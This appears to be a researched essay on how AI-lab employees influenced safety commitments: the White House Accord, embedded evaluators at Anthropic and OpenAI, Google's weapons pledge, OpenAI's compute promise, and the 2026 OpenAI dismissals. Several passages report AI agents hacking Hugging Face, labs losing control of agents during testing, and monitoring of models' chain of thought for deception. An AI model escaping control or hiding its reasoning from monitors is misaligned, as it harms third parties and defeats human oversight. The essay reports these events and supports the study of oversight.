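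The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, attributes the change in Trump's position mainly to public fear of AI before the November elections. In a Quinnipiac University poll, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who supported stricter limits. Eastland says warnings from former AI company employees contributed to that fear, as did the hacks by OpenAI's agents. Staff may therefore have influenced their companies indirectly, through voters and a president who wanted those voters' support. However, all four layers concern checks within each company, not the international effort to develop pacing tools that employees had requested in July.

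Anthropic put its pledge into practice in October through an agreement with METR, the model-testing organisation. The negotiations were difficult. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more open. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story, gives the agreement's final terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's researchers as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

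On 16 November, OpenAI announced a narrower pilot with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The main terms compare as follows.

| | Anthropic's agreement with METR | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR employees, with access that Amodei promised would be permanent | Six people from Apollo for four months; Transluce for six weeks, with about eight more planned in 2027; METR studies one large training run |
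| Systems | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, apart from customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, data and records, depending on the assessment; no access to the internal messaging system |
| Conversations with staff | Encouraged by the company | Mostly with approved employees; if others approach Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
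| Publication | Anthropic has no veto; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Apollo will publish two reports, with possible redactions; Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees at all. Such conversations help evaluators because employees, in Von Arx's words, "tell you what you're missing". An employee whose managers have brushed aside a worry could also take it to an embedded evaluator who is free to listen and publish, instead of resigning or going to a journalist. An evaluator who has to notify the company first is much less useful for that purpose.

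In a later post on the pilot, Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they plainly fall short of Altman's promise. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job of embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo may report a refusal to confirm, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

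OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. A spokesperson told NPR that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. This is an improvement on the company's earlier practice. Apollo will have four months. After the Hugging Face incident, outside investigators spent a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), an article critical of the pilot from a magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

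At least one insider tried to hold OpenAI to the stronger version. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week there. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations, since Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access. He writes that nobody had a good answer. Altman's promise gave Balesni a clear standard to appeal to, which most insiders lack, but no power to enforce it.

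The two programmes probably also had different causes. Anthropic made its promise 17 days before the Accord, and its terms with METR go well beyond what the Accord requires, so the White House can't be the main explanation. OpenAI presented its pilot as supporting its commitments under the Accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, did not mention Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the political pressure on OpenAI, which California sued that week over what the state called a loss of control of its models. Staff may have helped bring about both programmes, but the case for their influence is stronger at Anthropic, where the share of employees who had signed the July letter was, on Trask's figures, about three times OpenAI's, although Anthropic's leaders also needed the least persuading.

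Inspection can have drawbacks for a company even when it doesn't slow the work. On 5 November, METR published a review of what Anthropic's August Risk Report says about automated research. NPR reports that the review's findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development prompted new calls for regulation. A company that cared only about appearances would have had good reason to keep such a reviewer out. Even Anthropic, though, chooses its own evaluators, and METR is the only one with this level of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

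In early December, the companies that signed the Accord agreed on dates for carrying it out. By 31 December 2026, each has to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, and the companies aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that these commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. OpenAI could meet the December deadline without giving anyone the access that Altman promised in September.

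## Whether changes won by employees last

OpenAI was already falling short of Altman's promise on outside evaluators two months after he made it. Three older gains have also been reversed or weakened. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon drone contract, Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, but it has since dropped the pledge. In 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of its computing power, but it has since dissolved the team. Anthropic published the first safety framework that same year, and its main rivals soon imitated it. Anthropic has kept the framework but given up the strictest promise in it.

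### Google's pledge on weapons

In September 2017, Google signed a contract that let the US Defense Department use its AI tools to analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. Employees who objected wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to cancel it. The letter had more than 3,000 signatures by mid-April 2018 (Fortune, 2018). Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported more than 4,000 signatures and at least a dozen resignations by the start of June. A source quoted by The Express Tribune put the signatures above 6,400. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees, so roughly 5% to 8% of them signed.

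On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019 and that Google would not seek another. She also said that Google "will not pursue similar DoD contracts", according to an email to the petition's signers quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). Google probably would not have stopped then without pressure from employees, although Greene told staff that "we've always said this was an 18-month contract". Her division was trying hard to break into government work and was pursuing a much larger Pentagon contract, known as JEDI, so it had good reason to want a follow-on.

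The protest also seems to have produced a written rule. In April, Greene had told a staff meeting that Google was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them. She apologised that the company had signed the contract without any. On 7 June, Google published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, anything else whose main purpose or use was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The same day, Greene (2018) told customers in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that the company had worked closely with its leading AI researchers on the principles. Google said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

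Google kept to the pledge in at least one expensive case. In October 2018, it withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been the deciding factor.

The 2018 pledge did not clearly rule out Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to Israel. The pledge covered technology whose main purpose was to injure people and barely addressed general-purpose tools that an army might also use. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the project serves Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers. Google has said the project was not intended for sensitive weapons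 or intelligence work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*.

The pledge lasted six years and eight months. In February 2025, Google announced new principles in *Responsible AI*, without the list of forbidden applications. Google now promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of a piece of work "substantially outweigh potential risks". It said that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by countless organisations, that governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, and that democracies needed to lead a global competition in AI and support national security.

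Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until 2026, thinks the new wording is no longer a principle. Turner (2026), *Why I left Google DeepMind*, argues that a principle is a commitment a company makes in advance, so that it can't talk itself out of it when the benefits look large. By his account, Demis Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, told staff that the principles hadn't changed. Hassabis may have meant that Google still reviews each project carefully. But Google has dropped the rule staff won in 2018, which settled some cases in advance.

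The protest had a lasting effect on the Pentagon. A New York Times report from March 2026, which Turner quotes, says some officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had given up Maven eight years earlier. The protest may also have left Google with a habit of internal review. In February 2026, Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, although its entry had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google had set up reviews of this kind to apply the 2018 principles, and they may have continued after the rule they were meant to enforce had ended.

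The protest by Google's employees changed what their company did, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers. The data-analysis company Palantir now supplies a system of that name, which helps military staff identify possible targets.

### The letters of 2026

Early in 2026, the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk. On 26 February, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to refuse the same demands. The letter had more than 450 signatures at first, almost 400 of them from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The total later reached nearly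 900, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon the next day. Within days it renegotiated the terms to ban deliberate use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. Altman admitted in a post to employees, which he later made public and Axios quoted, that the company had rushed and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Fortune (2026) that the new wording significantly improved the terms on surveillance but did not address autonomous weapons.

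Employees were only partly responsible for the new safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon contract. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* reports that customers were cancelling ChatGPT accounts and switching to Anthropic's Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store. Altman had also said before signing that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), so staff and customers were holding him to a position he had already taken publicly. It is hard to check whether OpenAI and the Pentagon keep to the new terms because OpenAI published only part of the contract. Some employees wanted independent lawyers to read all of it. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal.

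Google's staff protested for longer but achieved less. Turner had concluded that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, but might listen to a few people it would struggle to replace. This is close to Roy Bahat's argument about scarce talent. Turner focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner and a few friends collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to Dean. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body, and experts in military and surveillance law helped him improve it.

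Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a rare public step for a Google executive. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but Turner never heard what they concluded. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that managers kept assuring staff that Google would not give in. More than 600 employees then signed a letter to Pichai. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed the deal on the afternoon of Monday 27 April. Many employees learned of it from the news.

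Google's agreement with the Pentagon states that the company's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to legal experts, the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect these limits. Bullock reads the agreement as also requiring Google to adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

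Turner believes the protest at least made the Pentagon hesitate. Turner had recruited Dean and almost half of the other signers from DeepMind for the court brief, and the New York Times reported that the brief had added to officials' worries that Google might back out again. That may have delayed the deal, but as far as outsiders can tell, it didn't improve the terms.

The case leaves open whether a star researcher could have stopped Google. Turner infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to leave, but Dean has not given his own account. Dean left Google by early August, though no public information connects his departure with the deal. Turner also left, as did a director of Android security and, in October, the DeepMind researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori.

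Employees had less power than in 2018. A former Google employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry. The former employee also said that Google had made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven protest. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, and that Anthropic had suffered for refusing them. The protest was also smaller than in 2018. The April letter eventually gathered about 1,000 names, roughly 0.5% of Alphabet's workforce, which had more than doubled since 2018.

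Outside pressure is a better explanation than the number of signers for why OpenAI made concessions and Google did not, since far more of the early signers worked at Google. OpenAI was losing customers within days, whereas a Google researcher told Nolan that many colleagues hadn't heard of the company's deal. Similarly, OpenAI changed its exit agreements in 2024 only after they became a public embarrassment.

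### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who ran the company's alignment research. It said it would devote 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people.

Those last words meant that OpenAI could keep its promise even as the team's share of its computing power shrank. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and set aside 20 for the team. If the company's total doubled every year, those 20 units would be 10% of it after one year, 5% after two and about 1% after four.

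OpenAI doesn't seem to have given its Superalignment team the 20% of computing power it had promised. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and that the team never came close to receiving 20%. OpenAI had not explained how it would calculate the figure or when the team would get it, so the team had little basis for challenging the refusals.

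Sutskever and Leike resigned that same month. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it and moved the remaining members to other research groups. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In a longer statement, he and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had helped prepare the world for more powerful AI, that nobody had a proven method for reaching it safely, and that the company was willing to delay releases if a model needed more safety work. They did not say how much computing power the team had received.

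Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks OpenAI could have spared about 20% of its computing power for safety while it was small, but that rising costs and competition made this impossible. However, OpenAI had promised a fixed amount of older computing power, not 20% of everything it would ever have. Each new data centre made that amount easier to spare, which weakens his explanation. More likely, computing power was scarce when the team asked for it, and the people who decided thought other teams had stronger claims to it.

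The promise passes the first test, because OpenAI would probably not have announced such a team or such a number without Sutskever and Leike. But Sutskever was a co-founder and sat on the board, so this was hardly a victory for ordinary staff. The promise fails the other two tests, although some of the work continued at Anthropic, where Leike began leading similar research within weeks of leaving OpenAI.

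OpenAI has kept rearranging its safety staff since then. In October 2024, it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for more powerful AI. In February 2026, it broke up a small Mission Alignment team less than 18 months after creating it, and called this a routine reorganisation. It also ended its Preparedness team later that year. OpenAI generally explains these changes by saying that safety work should be part of every team's job. That can be a sound way to run a company, but it makes a promise of resources harder to check, because there is no separate team whose budget people can ask about.

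On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in July. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta alleges that the attack was "the predictable result" of an internal culture that puts growth and developing models quickly ahead of safety and accountability. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint cites OpenAI's own reports to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 separate attacks.

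OpenAI disputes this account. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single OpenAI out for a problem every major lab has identified. He also said the company has since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the suit's claims. A win for Bonta would not show that a better-funded Superalignment team would have prevented the attack, since the team studied longer-term problems than the security of a test environment.

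The incident did, however, lead to some of what the 2023 promise had not delivered for safety work. In August, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It also said it was investing significantly more in catching misbehaviour by its models. It made these commitments after an embarrassing failure, while several states were demanding answers.

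### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was written mostly by the company's leaders. In a conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic released in December 2024, Dario Amodei traced the idea to discussions in late 2022 with Paul Christiano, who then headed the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Amodei said he had written at least one of the many drafts. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, became the first Responsible Scaling Officer. Employees below them helped develop the policy and have done most of the work of applying it, but they did not have to win it from reluctant leaders.

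The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe would need stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models became dangerous faster than it could build those safeguards.

OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. 80,000 Hours credits Anthropic's example, which is plausible given the timing and the frameworks' resemblance to Anthropic's policy. Governments were also pushing for such policies. Britain had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish frameworks at a second summit in Seoul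 in May 2024. Staff at OpenAI and DeepMind who favored such frameworks could then cite a rival's document, and soon a public promise, in internal arguments.

Anthropic carried out one of its most important commitments in May 2025, when it applied the stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. But a few days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard those safeguards had to meet to exclude some attacks by insiders with access to its systems. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for weakening the requirement just before it had to comply. SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, had similarly objected that an earlier revision, in October 2024, replaced some measurable thresholds with vaguer descriptions.

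The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its promise to keep its own models' risks acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Its main reason was that a careful company that stopped alone would let the least careful ones set the pace, and would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It also said that the science of testing was less clear-cut than it had hoped, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the highest security requirements without a government's help. Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone if rivals were racing ahead.

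Critics had a strong reply: the original promise was meant to withstand competition. A company that will stop only if its rivals do has not promised much. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME he saw the change as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the technology. He welcomed the emphasis on public reporting, but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Both sides may be right, since a promise the company could not have kept would have protected nobody, but removing it also took away a standard that employees could have cited when the company came under pressure.

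OpenAI had loosened its framework in a similar way in April 2025. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that it admitted the change publicly and judged that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google tightened DeepMind's framework in February 2025, adding security recommendations, a procedure for preventing misuse, and an approach to models that might deliberately undermine human control. It announced these additions in the same post in which it dropped the weapons pledge.

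Turner thinks Google's Pentagon contract could undercut the company's safety framework, which discusses monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the written reasoning it produces before it acts, for signs of deception. He expects Google's model to run on classified military computers that are cut off from Google, where by default no trained staff would do this monitoring. He is guessing at the technical arrangement. But if he is right, one part of the company has agreed to a contract that removes the conditions a safety team's rule depends on, even though the rule itself hasn't changed.

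### What might make a gain last

| | Google's weapons pledge | OpenAI's 20% promise | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it have happened anyway? | Probably not without the protest | Probably not without Sutskever and Leike | Probably, since the chief executive helped write it |
| Did the company carry it out? | Largely, though the wording left gaps | No, according to people familiar with the team | Partly, with safeguards applied but some standards lowered first |
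| Did it last? | Six years and eight months | Ten months | The framework survives; the promise to stop alone lasted about two and a half years |
| Did it have a dedicated budget? | It needed little money, but meant refusing contracts | Promised, but with no schedule or agreed measure | No fixed amount |
| Did rivals copy it? | Not widely enough to protect Google from competition | No | Yes, and governments then asked for it |
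| Could outsiders check it? | Only when contracts became public | No | Increasingly, through published reports and outside reviewers |

All three companies wrote their commitments down, so writing can't explain why one lasted longer than another. Having a written version did make changes visible. Journalists noticed within hours that Google's list of forbidden applications was gone, and critics could compare each version of Anthropic's policy with the last. An unwritten norm could have disappeared without anyone knowing when. But the executives who publish a rule can usually rewrite it, and none of these commitments gave employees a vote on changes.

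Money appears to matter most when it reaches the people doing the work before enthusiasm fades. The Superalignment team had a numerical pledge of computing power but controlled none of it, so it had to ask each time it needed some. If the pledge had specified an amount, a deadline and a person responsible for delivery, missing it would at least have been a clear breach that the team could take to the board.

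A commitment gets some protection when rivals copy it, because a company that drops a practice its rivals keep looks reckless. Copying probably helped safety frameworks survive until California and the European Union wrote them into law, and a company now can't drop its framework altogether without legal trouble. But companies copy loosened rules as readily as strict ones. OpenAI added an exception to its rules for cases where rivals are careless ten months before Anthropic cited competition as a reason for weakening its own commitments, and each lab that accepted the Pentagon's terms made it easier for the next to accept them.

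Outside checks have the least evidence behind them, since neither Google's pledge nor OpenAI's promise was subject to one. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have reported in late 2023 that the team wasn't getting the computing power it was promised, while Sutskever and Leike were still there to use the finding. Anthropic's embedded evaluators may do this for its framework, but they arrived only in October 2026, after Anthropic had dropped the framework's most important promise. Evaluators also can only report that a company has broken a rule, and can't prevent it from changing the rule first.

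Whether a promise lasts may depend more on how much harder it becomes to keep than on any of these features. Google kept its pledge while military AI was a modest business it could do without, and dropped it once the market had become large and refusing carried political penalties. Anthropic could easily promise to stop in 2023, when none of its models were dangerous enough to require it. If so, employees would probably have to work hardest to defend a gain several years after winning it, when many of the people who fought for it may have left.

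Anthropic, however, refused the Pentagon's demands and kept its limits on surveillance and weapons at great commercial risk. In the same month, it gave up its promise to stop even if its competitors didn't. Turner concludes that some companies do stand firm, but that society can't rely on them to do so. Amodei had personally and publicly committed himself to the limits on surveillance and weapons, which suggests that a commitment lasts longer when the company's leader is attached to it. If so, a rule that employees want but the leadership dislikes is less likely to last.

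Three cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations. A commitment may or may not be written down, paid for, copied or checked, which gives 16 possible combinations, and the three cases cover at most three of them. All three are also famous, partly because something went wrong, while a safeguard that an engineer added in 2021 and that still works would attract no attention. The cases also differ in age. Google's weapons pledge was still in force three years after the company made it, so the survival of safety frameworks to late 2026 is weak evidence that they will last. A better study would take every public safety commitment that the leading labs made between, say, 2018 and 2024, record which of these features each one had at the start, and count how many were still in force and as strict after three and six years.

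Some of Google DeepMind's British staff are seeking union recognition, which executives couldn't withdraw on their own. On 12 November 2026, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they have enough support for a recognition ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The ballot would cover roughly 1,000 people, and Google would have to respect the result. A union official says managers treated earlier talks as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google says it has acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. Many of the staff involved object to military contracts, but recognition imposed under British law obliges an employer to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. Winning the ballot would therefore not give them a say over how the Pentagon uses their work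 unless Google agreed to discuss it.

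## What happens to employees who object

Most staff at AI companies have no union, so anyone who objects to a safety decision relies on the employer's tolerance, its internal rules and the law. Some employees suffer little for objecting but change nothing. Months before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats, citing the New York Times, described this exchange in a letter to Sam Altman on 29 October 2026. Other employees have lost their jobs after objecting, and they and their employers usually disagree about why.

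### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies.

All three had helped write a 2025 paper, led by Korbak and Balesni, urging companies to keep models' chains of thought readable so that people can monitor them. At OpenAI, Korbak investigated why this "monitorability" had dropped in the company's Astra models. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for behaviour their makers didn't intend and tried to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined "pacing", a term later used in the July petition.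 According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed that petition.

Korbak and Balesni also helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside investigator. The Wall Street Journal later reconstructed what led to the dismissals in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Over the summer, workers at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist at the time, drafted a proposal asking companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it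 with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the proposal with him.

OpenAI's staff also disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety, wanted to protect the company's intellectual property, while Korbak warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help examine the records. Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

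On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its reasoning visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. All three and Greenblatt deny being The Information's source.

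The three say OpenAI gave them different reasons:

- **Korbak** wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR. Nobody told him what he had said or done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job", he replied in a post that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. He believes OpenAI dismissed him for months of warnings that it was losing the ability to monitor its models.
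- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denies, and publicly invited the company to put any specific concerns in writing.
- **Wang** says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier. The executive's messages appeared mixed with her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

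OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced by Financial Express. They said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They added that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would keep forgiving good-faith mistakes. OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct to Fortune and did not mention METR as a cause. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company hadn't approved Signal for such use, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She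 also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the mailbox as such.

### What remains unproven

OpenAI has not said publicly which information it thinks the three researchers mishandled, and they say it never told them in writing. The House Democrats asked the company what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them. They also asked whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and set a deadline of 13 November. Without answers, outsiders can't compare what the researchers did with the rules they allegedly broke.

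OpenAI's account is plausible. The design of its models is one of its most valuable secrets, and a company investigating a leak has good reason to question employees who were talking to the suspected leaker on an unapproved app. Disappearing messages also destroy records that could show whether those employees were innocent. Employers often keep personnel matters private, so OpenAI may have evidence even though it hasn't given details.

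The researchers' account is plausible too. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, and the researchers say in their letter that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation. The reasons Korbak and Wang say they heard in private also don't match what the company said in public. Employment lawyers treat changing explanations as a possible sign that an employer is hiding its real reason. However, OpenAI may have found more than it told the researchers when it dismissed them.

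A third possibility is that the researchers broke a rule, but OpenAI would have overlooked it in less outspoken employees. Testing this would require knowing what the rules were in August, who made the decision, and how other staff were treated. The security team also called in other people. If some of them had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, that would support the researchers. Balesni has said that part of him hopes it was only a bad investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

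The dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord, which includes a commitment to use an external auditor or evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for doing so. The three writers help whistleblowers, and Turner had recently left Google DeepMind, so they are hardly neutral. The timing proves little, because OpenAI had started questioning the researchers before it signed.

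The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI still works with METR, which has a place in the November pilot of embedded evaluators, though with less access than Altman had promised.

### Why others may keep quiet

The case could silence other employees whichever account is right. Colleagues have reason to stop pressing safety concerns if OpenAI dismissed the researchers for doing so. If the reason was instead a serious breach that OpenAI won't describe, colleagues can't tell which of their own habits might count as one. Korbak says people throughout Silicon Valley consider disappearing messages a basic security practice. A cautious employee might avoid outside researchers altogether, although OpenAI says many of its staff work with them productively.

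The uncertainty is worst for the employees who could give outsiders the best-informed warnings. They handle the most sensitive material and have the most reason to discuss it with evaluators, so they run the greatest risk of saying too much.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He has a grievance against the company and was describing other people's feelings, so this is weak evidence of how many employees are afraid. But OpenAI's leaders evidently thought staff needed reassurance. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company does not "terminate employees for raising concerns" and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations.

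One of those recommendations was to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could do this without admitting that it was wrong to dismiss anyone. Its November pilot partly does this by approving particular employees to talk to evaluators, but employees who aren't approved may become even more reluctant to talk.

### Earlier cases at Google and OpenAI

In late 2020, managers at Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions for doing so, including an explanation of who had objected and why, and said she would otherwise agree on a date to leave. Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google dismissed her. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant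 research and was submitted too late for a proper review. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter protesting her treatment.

The team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. Google locked Mitchell out of her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February. It said she had copied confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Journalists reported that she had used a program to search her messages for evidence of that treatment. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about racial and gender inequity and about Gebru's departure.

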